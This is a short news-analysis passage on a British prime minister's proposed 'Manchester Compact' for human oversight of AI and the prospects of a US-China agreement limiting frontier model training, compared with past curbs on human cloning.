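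On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A company could accept all of these principles and still train a more capable model. None of the governments has asked people to regard AI researchers as immoral, and doing so would be awkward for governments that depend on those researchers.

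The talks could still lead to a meaningful limit. American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the field, whereas anyone with a fertility laboratory might have tried human cloning. The governments would have to agree on what to measure and let inspectors into their countries' data centres. Fear of losing control of AI gives both a reason to try, even if neither public despises the people who build it.
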